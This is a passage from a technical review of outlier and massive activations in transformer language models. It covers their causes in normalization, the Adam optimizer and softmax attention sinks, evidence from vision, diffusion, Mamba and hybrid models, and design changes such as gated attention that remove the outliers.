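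This chain of effects would explain why Llama-2-7B collapses when its massive activations are set to zero but not when they are set to their mean. Using the mean leaves the divisor almost unchanged. However, Sun and colleagues didn't trace the damage through the layers, so the last steps are still an inference.

A spike can cause trouble just by shrinking. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shrinks the massive activation by 75%. If both spikes in the example shrank by 75%, RMSNorm would restore them to 55 and 32, and the other entries would still be tiny. But if only the larger spike shrank, from 2,600 to 650, the normalized spikes would be about 25 and 59. Later layers would then receive a different constant from the one they had adapted to. The table shows how far the vector turns when only the larger spike changes.

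| Larger spike | Change | Angle from the original vector |
|---|---|---|
| 7,800 | Tripled | 19° |
| 5,200 | Doubled | 14° |
| 2,600 | None | 0° |
| 650 | Cut by 75% | 37° |
| 0 | Removed | 60° |

Enlarging the spike cannot turn this vector by more than 30°, because the vector only moves closer to an axis it was already near. This may be why models tolerate an enlarged super weight but not a missing one. It also suggests how a model could collapse while its attention sinks persist. The first token would still differ from all the others, but it would supply the wrong constant.

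### Why Adam might favour single coordinates

The amplifier explains how a token's vector can become very long, but not why nearly all of that length comes from one or two positions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that the positions should be interchangeable, because every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through full matrices. If we rotated the stream and applied matching rotations to all the matrices, the model would compute the same function with different coordinates. A large feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction, spread over many positions.

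They confirmed this on a 200-million-parameter model whose normalization had one learned factor for the whole vector instead of one per position. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. Yet before the rotation, some positions had much larger values than others. The model's design didn't require this, so they suspected the training process, particularly the Adam optimizer.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter $\theta_j$: $m_j$, the average of its recent gradients, and $v_j$, the average of their squares. At learning rate $\eta$, it makes the update

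$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If a parameter's gradient is always 1, Adam moves it by about $\eta$ per step. If the gradient is always 0.001, Adam still moves it by about $\eta$, while plain gradient descent would move it a thousand times less. Because Adam does this separately for each parameter, the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, offer a helpful thought experiment. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate it back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as before, but Adam gives a different one.

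In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) also came to suspect the optimizer by elimination. GPT-2 and Llama both have outliers, but only GPT-2 has biases in its feed-forward blocks, so those biases can't be the general cause. The researchers also noticed that the largest weights act on the outlier positions, which stay the same whatever the text. This suggested that the optimizer had given those weights unusually large updates. *S2D* (2026) argues that the main directions in a model's weights carry meaning, while their extreme sizes are mostly artifacts of the optimizer.

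This argument shows that Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes, but it doesn't explain why Adam should put a large value on one axis. A simple calculation even suggests the opposite. On the first step, Adam moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about $\eta$, so it moves further when the gradient is spread over more coordinates. A gradient of (1, 0) produces a step of length about $\eta$, while a gradient of the same length spread over both coordinates, (0.71, 0.71), produces a step of length about 1.41$\eta$. Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question.

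One possibility is that Adam takes larger average steps on weights whose gradients are steady. A constant that is useful in every text should produce a small gradient that rarely changes sign. If the gradient is 0.01 with almost no noise, Adam moves the weight by nearly the full $\eta$. If the same weight also handles word-specific information, so that its gradient fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\sqrt{v_j}$ rises to about 0.1 and the average step falls to a tenth of $\eta$. Weights that contribute only to the constant could therefore grow fastest.

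This is a guess, but a measurement by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues fits it. They calculated how one more step of AdamW, a common version of Adam, would change the massive activations in a trained model. The step would enlarge them, mainly because of the averages AdamW had already stored. The newest batch of text would have much less effect, and weight decay would tend to shrink them. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) offers related evidence, since its models developed smaller outliers with a larger $\epsilon$, which makes Adam adapt less to each parameter.

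*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Adam-style optimizers are still the most common choice for training language models, so if the argument is right, it applies widely. But it mainly explains why so few numbers are critical. In the example above, the two spikes together have a length of about 3,000. If that length were spread evenly over all 4,096 positions, each would hold about 47, and RMSNorm would still divide by about 46.9. The word-specific content would be just as small, and later layers could depend on the constant just as much, but zeroing any one position would hardly matter.

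Without Adam's bias toward single coordinates, the neuron that creates the spike would write through thousands of moderate weights in the down-projection instead of one or two critical ones. The model could then lose any one of those weights safely, but it might still depend on the constant and collapse if it lost the whole neuron.

### A by-product or a safeguard

Fahradyan and colleagues disagree that massive activations are only a by-product. They argue that these values make a network more robust to adversarial changes, meaning small input changes chosen to alter its answer. A neuron with a ReLU activation switches on or off at a boundary, where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The distance from an input $x$ to that boundary is

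$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

If one entry of $x$ is huge and the matching entry of $w$ isn't close to zero, $x$ is far from the boundary where the neuron switches on or off, so a small change to the input is unlikely to switch it. During training, massive activations and robustness tended to appear together in the networks studied, which included Pythia-160M.

They also zeroed the largest activations in three trained models. "Unchanged answers" in the table is the share of answers, correct or not, that stayed the same under an adversarial change.

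| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| Small vision transformer | Four largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Small GPT | Four largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-160M | Six largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |

Zeroing random activations instead had little effect. But zeroing the largest ones also lowered accuracy considerably, and a damaged model may change its answers easily for many reasons. Setting the activations to their mean rather than zero would better control for the loss of a constant.

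Normalization would also automatically add some robustness. In the RMSNorm example, the spikes make the first token's other entries about 235 times smaller than they would be without the spikes, and they shrink small disturbances to those entries by the same factor. Massive activations could therefore protect the tokens that have them even if they didn't develop for that purpose. This effect wouldn't directly protect the many tokens without spikes.

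### What doesn't transfer to BERT

Most of this explanation doesn't apply to BERT. Its first token can attend to the whole text, so attention doesn't reduce to one fixed matrix for that token. Its feed-forward blocks don't multiply two projections of the input, so the quadratic formula doesn't follow. Because BERT is post-norm, a huge value can't pass unchanged from an early block to a late one.

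BERT's outliers instead depend heavily on parameters that LayerNorm applies in every layer. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) found that LayerNorm's scaling factors amplify the outliers, and that the output has milder outliers without those factors. This fits what Kovaleva and colleagues found, since they had to zero the scaling factors and biases throughout the model to damage it severely.

Rescaling is also much weaker in BERT. In layer 11, ordinary LayerNorm outputs are typically about 0.8 in size. If position 308 holds −4, zeroing it changes the vector's size by about 1.5%, and zeroing even a value of −10 would change it by about 9%. The next LayerNorm would therefore rescale the other entries only slightly, compared with the 235-fold change in the Llama-like example. BERT's severe degradation must come mostly from the effect of the missing values themselves on later layers.

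The argument about Adam could still apply to BERT, which Google also trained with Adam. It would help explain why BERT's outliers occupy the same few coordinates in layer after layer. But BERT's LayerNorm also has a separate scaling factor and bias for each coordinate, so Adam isn't the only part of BERT's training that acts on each coordinate separately.

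## Whether the outliers require language data or softmax attention

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from transformers that use softmax attention and are trained on text, where word frequencies are skewed. Models that lack one of these two features can help separate the explanations. If outliers come from skewed word frequencies, a transformer trained on images or proteins shouldn't have them. If they arise because softmax makes a head put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful, they should appear in any model with softmax attention, whatever its data, and in no model without it.

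| Kind of model | Frequency account predicts | Attention account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, protein and audio transformers | No outliers | Outliers |
| Diffusion language models | Outliers | Outliers |
| State-space language models such as Mamba | Outliers | No outliers |
| Hybrids with a few softmax layers | Outliers | Outliers where the softmax layers need them |

The account based on feed-forward layers, normalization and Adam is harder to test this way, because most of these models use all three. Finding large values also doesn't show that a model needs them. OPT-6.7B has massive activations but works just as well when they are set to zero, so a researcher has to remove the outliers to find out.

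### Images, proteins and sound

Puccetti and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in a vision transformer. They found two candidates, dimensions 759 and 187, and tested the model with them disabled on two image-classification benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (100 categories).

| Dimensions disabled | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 92.5 |
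| Two random ones | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| 759 | 98.6 | 92.3 |
| 187 | 98.6 | 90.5 |
| 759 and 187 | 98.5 | 84.9 |

On CIFAR-100, disabling both dimensions doubles the error rate. Accuracy falls by more than the sum of the drops from disabling each one separately, as often happened in BERT. The damage is still mild compared with a fall to 1%, the accuracy of random guessing. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so easy that the model keeps its few categories far apart even without the outliers.

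An image patch is a block of pixel values and doesn't come from a vocabulary, so the result counts against the strict frequency account. A looser version could still be true, because plain background patches are common in images, and Bondarenko and colleagues found that most outliers in their vision transformer were at such patches. Nobody has measured whether the values at 759 and 187 correlate with how common a patch is.

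The vision transformer differs from BERT in both architecture and task, so the smaller damage doesn't show that images make a model less dependent on outliers. The vision transformer is pre-norm, while BERT is not. GPT-2 is also pre-norm, and it too lost little when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one dimension.

Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in ESM, which they describe as trained on protein sequences, or in Wav2Vec, which is trained on audio. Both are transformers with softmax attention, so this is evidence against a simple version of the attention account. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the outliers are absent because both models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, compared with tens of thousands in language models.

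That reason fits the protein model better than Wav2Vec. The most common amino acid is only about nine times as common as the rarest, while "the" is many thousands of times as common as a rare English word. But Wav2Vec's input is sound waves, and its small vocabulary is the set of letters it can output. The vision transformer has outliers without word-like input either, so the lack of such input doesn't by itself prevent them. Wav2Vec and the protein model also differ from BERT in size and training, so their lack of outliers could have several causes.

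### Constants in vision transformers

Massive activations appear in some vision transformers but not others. Sun and colleagues, who named massive activations, examined three models of the same "large" size trained in different ways. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 to match different views of one image, and MAE to reconstruct hidden patches. CLIP and DINOv2 each had fewer than four massive activations per image, in fixed dimensions but at patches that changed from image to image. MAE had none, but its dimension 927 had large values at every token, which is closer to an outlier dimension. The smallest DINOv2 model had no massive activations either.

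All of these models use softmax attention, so softmax alone can't be enough to produce massive activations. The training objective and the model's size seem to matter too.

Sun and colleagues changed the two largest activations in CLIP at layer 13, where they first appear. Setting them to zero significantly lowered image-classification accuracy, while setting them to their means made almost no difference. These results match their findings in Llama-2, so a model can come to depend on a constant without being trained as a language model.

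Some vision transformers have extra learned tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image. The paper that introduced registers suggested that these tokens gather information about the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations occurred at only one register. Sun and colleagues replaced all four registers at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, which removed anything they could convey about a particular image. The largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and accuracy in the three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 points, so the registers seem to supply constants.

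Transformers that generate images by gradually removing noise also have large values. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the size of these values depends mainly on the time step, which marks how much noise has been removed, and hardly at all on the text prompt. The values could therefore act as a constant that is reset at each step, although this comparison doesn't show what happens when they are removed.

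### One critical channel in LLaDA-8B

LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, trained from scratch to fill in hidden tokens. Its design is almost identical to Llama-3.1-8B's. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, May 2026) reported that position 3848 in LLaDA-8B's vectors has very large values at every token through the first half of the layers, up to five times as large as those at the next largest position.

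The team removed this channel and tested the model on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For comparison, they removed the channel with the largest values from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Channel removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 3848 | 83% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 291 | 83% | 79% |

When asked about the price of some glasses, the damaged LLaDA just repeated the word "buy". The evidence from super weights contradicts Conzelmann and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary language models of this size have no comparable weakness. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy falls to chance after losing five rows of two matrices.

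The comparison may have missed the channels where Llama is most vulnerable, because it seems to have ranked channels by their size averaged over tokens, and a massive activation occurs at only a few tokens. The largest activation in Llama-2-7B is typically 2,557. If a value that size occurred at one token out of 2,048, it would add only about 1.2 to the channel's average. A fairer test would remove the positions that hold Llama-3.1-8B's massive activations.

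LLaDA's outlier resembles BERT's outlier dimensions more than Llama's massive activations. Both LLaDA and BERT were trained to fill in masked words, and in both, outliers appear in the same dimension at most tokens. Both also attend to words on both sides of a token, so the mechanism that triggers spikes at Llama's first token wouldn't work in LLaDA.

The attention account has trouble with such a channel. If the channel has the same value at every token, it adds the same amount $c$ to all of a head's scores for a given query, and softmax cancels it:

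$$\frac{e^{s_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The cancellation is only approximate, because the channel's values vary somewhat and the rotary scheme makes $c$ depend on distance. But a value shared by all tokens is a poor way to mark one of them as the sink. Blocking attention sinks also does little harm to diffusion language models, as noted earlier, whereas removing this channel ruins LLaDA.

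A learned constant seems more likely, as Conzelmann and colleagues also suggest. Vectors from early layers, even 15 or more layers apart, point in almost the same direction, largely because of this channel. If the channel dominates each token's vector, it also largely sets the divisor in RMSNorm, so removing it would rescale every token. Setting the channel to its mean would test this, but the paper reports no such test.

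It is also unclear whether diffusion training causes the outlier. The team trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, one by diffusion and one by ordinary next-word prediction. The diffusion model's early layers were more similar to one another than the other model's were, but it had no dominant channel. The team says that such outliers appear only in much larger models. But BERT-small, which is smaller than either model, has an outlier dimension, so size may not be the only reason the diffusion model lacks one.

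LLaDA is another example of how robustness to pruning can hide a model's dependence on a critical part. After Wanda removed half its weights, LLaDA scored almost twice as high as Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Wanda keeps the weights that read the critical channel because their inputs are very large.

### Outliers in Mamba, which has no softmax

Mamba is a state-space model, meaning that it reads a text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state. For one entry of the state, the update at token $t$ is

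$$h_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the input, $a$ is a positive constant, and $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the token. When $\Delta_t$ is close to zero, the state hardly changes. Mamba therefore has a built-in way to ignore a token, and nothing forces it to distribute a fixed amount of attention. The attention account gives no reason for it to develop outliers.

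Mamba, which has no softmax attention, also has outlier channels. Pierro and Abreu (2024), in *Mamba-PTQ*, counted a channel as an outlier if its largest value was more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean. Less than 1% of the channels in the three largest linear layers of each block were outliers. In the first of these layers, which reads from the residual stream, the outliers were mostly at the same positions throughout the model, as in BERT.

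Zeroing the outlier channels lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 44.25% to 0% in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and from 69.24% to 7.45% in a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The average over six tests fell much less, by 12.61% in the smaller model and 17.49% in the larger. Removing Llama-7B's super weight produced a similar contrast.

This is the strongest evidence that a language model can depend on outliers without softmax attention. But Pierro and Abreu didn't zero the same number of random channels as a control. They also removed several channels in many layers at once, so the experiment doesn't show that Mamba has anything like a super weight. And Mamba is trained on text, so its outliers could still come from word frequency. It would be easy to check whether their values track frequency, as Puccetti and colleagues did for BERT.

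Mamba may even have something like attention sinks. Writing out the update over many tokens shows how much token $i$ contributes to the output at token $t$:

$$C_t\, e^{-a(\Delta_{i+1} + \cdots + \Delta_t)}\, \Delta_i B_i u_i$$

Here $C_t$ converts the state into an output. The factor in front of $u_i$ acts as an attention weight, although these factors needn't sum to one. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) measured them in Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that the first token had the highest sink score of any position, and that its score rose with depth. This result is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that small transformers form no sinks without the sum-to-one rule. The Mamba measure is adapted from the one Gu's team used, which may explain some of the difference. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studied a similar "state sink" in Mamba-2 and concluded that its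 cause has no unique location in the model.

### Spikes before the softmax layers in hybrids

Many recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, combine a few softmax attention layers with a larger number of linear attention layers. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size state, much like Mamba, and has no softmax. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun et al., August 2026) used such hybrids to study how softmax affects massive activations. It examined 24-layer models with five kinds of linear attention, all trained on the same text.

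In models with two softmax layers, the largest value at the sink token peaked immediately before a softmax layer in at least 99.4% of cases, compared with 9.1% for a randomly chosen layer. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model that used Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, the peak was typically about 8 times the largest earlier value in the same stretch of layers, compared with about 1.2 times at ordinary tokens. With more softmax layers, the spikes persisted in the layers between them and gradually came to resemble the long plateau of an ordinary transformer.

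The researchers then trained new models, each with one softmax layer at layer 4, 12 or 20. The spike moved with the softmax layer, although it was weak when that layer was layer 4. The training text was the same each time, so word frequency can't explain the spike's location. In a detailed trace of one model, layer 11 wrote the large value at one token, and the softmax layer that followed used that token as a sink. That softmax layer's update then mostly cancelled the value.

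Su and colleagues removed the outliers from six Gated DeltaNet hybrids by zeroing the first token's four largest values at the input to every softmax attention layer. Each accuracy below is an average over ten tests.

| Parameters | Softmax layers | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, zeroed | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 2 | 36.0 | 26.1 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| 340M | 4 | 35.7 | 23.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
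| 340M | 8 | 46.6 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 51.7 |
| 1.3B | 2 | 62.5 | 25.9 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| 1.3B | 4 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| 1.3B | 8 | 65.4 | 34.8 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

None of these models collapses by the perplexity standard, but they get much worse at looking things up in the prompt. Averaged over the six models, accuracy at finding a long code in a text fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, while accuracy on PIQA fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. Hybrids rely on their softmax layers for exact recall, so this suggests that the deletion mainly disables those layers and leaves the rest of the model working. Zeroing four random values, tested in two of the models, hardly changed retrieval.

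Replacing the four values with a mean also did serious harm, but this doesn't show that the spikes carry information about the text. Su and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of one prompt, and since most tokens have no spike, this nearly removes the spikes. The result seems to contradict the evidence from Llama-2, but in that test Sun and colleagues averaged the massive activation over many texts, which preserves its size.

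Another control helps test the idea that collapse comes from normalization enlarging the first token's other entries. Su and colleagues zeroed the spikes but kept RMSNorm's divisor at its original value, so the other entries stayed small. The table gives average accuracy on four retrieval tests in the two models with eight softmax layers.

| Parameters | Intact | Spikes zeroed | Spikes zeroed, divisor kept |
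|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 28.9 | 4.5 | 15.2 |
| 1.3B | 47.1 | 28.9 | 22.3 |

Keeping the divisor unchanged reversed less than half of the loss in the smaller model and made the larger one worse. At least in these hybrids, much of the damage comes from losing the value itself, as would happen if the softmax layers depended on it to identify their sink.

Su and colleagues also traced similar spikes in 12 public hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters, some of which combine softmax attention with Mamba-2. They didn't test removing the spikes in those models or in any model with linear attention alone. A small pilot in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) suggests that less softmax doesn't always mean smaller values, since the largest value averaged 97.9 in its hybrid and 74.9 in its all-softmax model.

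### Different answers for different outliers

Results from the hybrids strongly support the attention account of massive activations at sink tokens. Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations cause sinks, and that sinks are therefore not an artifact of softmax. The two views are compatible, because massive activations do come before sinks when a model runs, but the position of the softmax layer during training determines where the model learns to produce them. MAE shows that softmax attention doesn't always lead to massive activations, so something else must also contribute.

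Outlier dimensions seem to require neither language data nor softmax attention. The vision transformer has them despite having no vocabulary, and similar channels appear in Mamba, which doesn't use softmax. This makes an explanation based on the optimizer and normalization more plausible, but these results barely test that explanation because it allows outliers in almost any model. It also doesn't explain why the protein and audio models lack them, and their absence there is still the best evidence here for the frequency account.

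These comparisons change several things at once, except for the hybrids that Su and colleagues trained and the small diffusion pair. Mamba replaces the whole attention block, and the vision, protein and audio models differ from BERT in data, task and training recipe. A cleaner test would change only the softmax and keep the rest of the transformer and its training text the same, as *Softpick* (2025) does.

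## Whether a model can be trained without the outliers

A direct way to find out what produces the outliers is to change one component, retrain the model and see whether they come back. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues did this with a Llama-style model of 7 billion parameters, training it from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text in most runs. (Their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which makes only 10 billion, so the number of steps is probably a misprint.)

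For each model they reported the perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio. In a text of $T$ tokens, let $A_{t,k}$ be the share of attention that a head gives to token $k$ when it processes token $t$. The average attention that token $k$ receives is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,k}$$

A head has a sink if some token in the first half of the text has an $\alpha_k$ above 0.3. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink, measured on 64-token texts. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46% and a largest activation of 3,818. The team reports one figure per setting and no spread between repeat runs, so perplexity differences of about 0.1 mean little.

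### Changing the normalization

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The extra RMSNorm limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. In a vector of 4,096 entries, no entry can exceed 64 after RMSNorm and before the learned scaling, so a single block would need a scaling factor of about 60 to write 3,818. The largest activation fell by 86%, but the sink ratio hardly changed. Sinks therefore don't need values in the thousands, and the third row suggests they don't need values in the hundreds either.

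DynamicTanh goes further because it removes the shared divisor. It transforms each entry separately:

$$y_j = \gamma_j \tanh(a x_j) + \beta_j$$

Here, a huge entry can't shrink the others, so a spike can no longer turn the first token into a nearly constant vector in the usual way. The spikes mostly disappeared, but the sink ratio rose to 61%. The model still used the first token as its sink, so it must have marked that token in some other way, which the team did not identify.

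### Changing the feed-forward blocks, the heads and the training

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Older feed-forward design (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| A single linear layer as the feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Feed-forward blocks replaced with attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| 512 heads of size 8, not 32 of size 128 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
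| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Slower averaging in AdamW ($\beta_2$ of 0.999, not 0.95) | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

GELU blocks don't multiply two projections of the input, yet their spikes are almost as large as SwiGLU's. In a model without a standard feed-forward block, the values build up over several layers and stay below 700.

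Small heads discourage sinks even when the total size of the heads is the same. Sun and colleagues think this is because a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the other keys.

Across training settings, the size of a spike was only loosely tied to the model's quality or its number of sinks. Removing weight decay tripled the largest activation, but the model got slightly worse and had fewer sinks. Doubling the training data halved the largest activation, but the model improved and had more sinks. This result is hard to reconcile with Bondarenko and colleagues' prediction that outliers keep growing as training continues. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* also reports a model whose outliers grew quickly early in training and then shrank as the learning rate fell.

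The model in the last row of the table has the largest spikes but few sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained on predictions so early in a text. It may form sinks in longer texts, which this test would not detect.

All of these runs used Adam. Kaul and colleagues suspected that Adam causes the outliers, so they designed a variant called OrthoAdam to prevent them. But in the normalization experiments, a model trained with ordinary AdamW had a largest activation of only 92. Adam may help concentrate large values in a few positions, but it doesn't produce massive activations in every model design.

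### Letting attention heads do nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing, giving them another way should make the sinks unnecessary. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two methods in 2023. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and then cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

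A negative $\gamma$ lets an attention weight be exactly zero, and a $\zeta$ above 1 lets it be exactly one. The researchers trained BERT-base with several settings of $\gamma$ and $\zeta$, then stored the model's weights and activations as 8-bit numbers.

| $\gamma$ | $\zeta$ | Perplexity | Largest activation | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| 0 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 741 | 1,469 |
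| −0.003 | 1 | 4.46 | 688 | 636 |
| −0.03 | 1 | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |

Allowing attention weights of exactly one made no difference, but allowing exact zeros shrank the largest activation about 37-fold, provided that $\gamma$ was far enough below zero. This condition probably depends on the length of the texts. Attention weights below $-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$ become zero, and this cutoff is 0.029 for the last row and 0.003 for the row above it. The training texts had up to 128 tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over a full-length text gives each token 0.0078. The larger cutoff turns all those weights into zeros, so the head can output zero even when its scores are equal, but with the smaller cutoff it still needs a sink. For the same reason, a fixed cutoff would probably work badly in a model that reads texts of very different lengths.

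Sun, Chen and colleagues instead gave each head a learned key and a learned value, which every token could attend to as if they were an extra token. A GPT-2 trained this way no longer developed massive activations. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a simpler version, which Wang describes as serving the same purpose. Each head has one learned score $b$, with no value vector attached:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

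When $b$ is much larger than the other scores, the attention weights on real tokens all approach zero.

Bondarenko and colleagues' second method was a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this idea at a larger scale. If $y$ is the output of the attention heads and $x$ is the normalized input at the current token, the gated output is

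$$y \odot \sigma(xW_g)$$

where $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The last column averages the largest activation over the layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
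| One number per output entry | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One number per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| The same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row is a good control because its gate has nearly the same form as the best one but can never close. With that gate, the sink and the large values both remain. In the best model, the gates let through only 11.6% of the signal on average. The gate also has to depend on the current token and differ between heads, as we would expect if each head's output needs to be turned off at different times.

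In the control, a gate that can't close still gives nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so the improvement doesn't come only from losing the sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part to the extra nonlinear step between two matrices.

Other teams have confirmed the main result. In Sun and colleagues' 7B model, a gate computed from the current token reduced the sink ratio to 4.5% and the largest activation to 202, with perplexity at 10.0. A gate computed only from the token's position left them at 41.1% and 1,755. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating cut attention to the first token about 13-fold in a 2.8B Pythia model.

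### Whether the outliers are useful

Sun and colleagues call the spikes an artifact because suppressing them did not make the model worse. *A Unified View* argues instead that outliers are useful because they enlarge the divisor in the normalization, which shrinks the other values in the vector. The study trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and reported the loss.

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
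|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values clipped at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |
| DynamicTanh with both kinds of gate | 53 | 1.969 |

Forbidding large values ruins an ordinary model's training, but the same model trains well with no value above 10 once its attention has gates. Gated normalization, which multiplies each normalized entry by another learned gate, lowers the loss a little further.

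The two studies disagree most clearly about DynamicTanh, which raised perplexity by about 29% in *A Unified View* but did not hurt performance in Sun and colleagues' runs. The most likely reason is the learning rate. *A Unified View* trained its standard model at 0.0043, but plain DynamicTanh trained stably only at 0.0005, the lowest rate the paper tried. Sun and colleagues trained both of their models at 0.0003. A rate that low would hide any advantage RMSNorm has in allowing faster training.

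The choice of feed-forward function fits the same pattern. Replacing SiLU in SwiGLU with a sigmoid, whose output can't exceed 1, reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss by 0.011. In a model with gated attention, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.002.

Most of this evidence fits the view that outliers are useful in the models that have them, but that a designer can replace them. A transformer benefits from being able to turn down a head or most of a vector. In the standard design it does this with sinks and outliers, but with explicit gates it can do so without them. The gains from replacing outliers seem to hold in larger models. In a mixture-of-experts model with about 24 billion parameters that already had gated attention, gated normalization raised the average score on 11 tests from 52.7 to 54.8.

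Shi and colleagues argue for weakening the sink rather than eliminating it. Blanking out the first token's whole input to attention lowered Qwen3-4B's scores almost to chance, but blanking out only some of the positions with large scaling factors raised its scores on five tests by 0.1 to 0.9 points. These gains are small, but they suggest that the usual massive activation is larger or more rigid than it needs to be.

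### Released models

Some released models include one of these changes. Gemma-2 normalizes each block's output, gpt-oss has the learned sink scores, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gated attention. *A Unified View* found that the largest activation in Qwen3-Next was only 38.5, while two positions in the older Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeded 1,000 at the first token. Qwen3-Next still has an outlier dimension, position 1572 in its token vectors, which is larger than the rest at every token. Gating seems to remove massive activations more reliably than outlier dimensions, which would also explain why the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention still had a value of 2,800.

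The evidence on gpt-oss conflicts. *A Unified View* reports that massive activations disappeared in gpt-oss, as expected if learned sink scores made them unnecessary. But *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) measured expert outputs of 43,008 and 54,272 in gpt-oss-20b. The output of 43,008 creates a peak at the first token that lasts from layer 6 to layer 16. The two studies may have examined different gpt-oss models or different tokens, but the direct measurement is hard to dismiss, so learned sink scores evidently don't always stop a model from producing massive activations.

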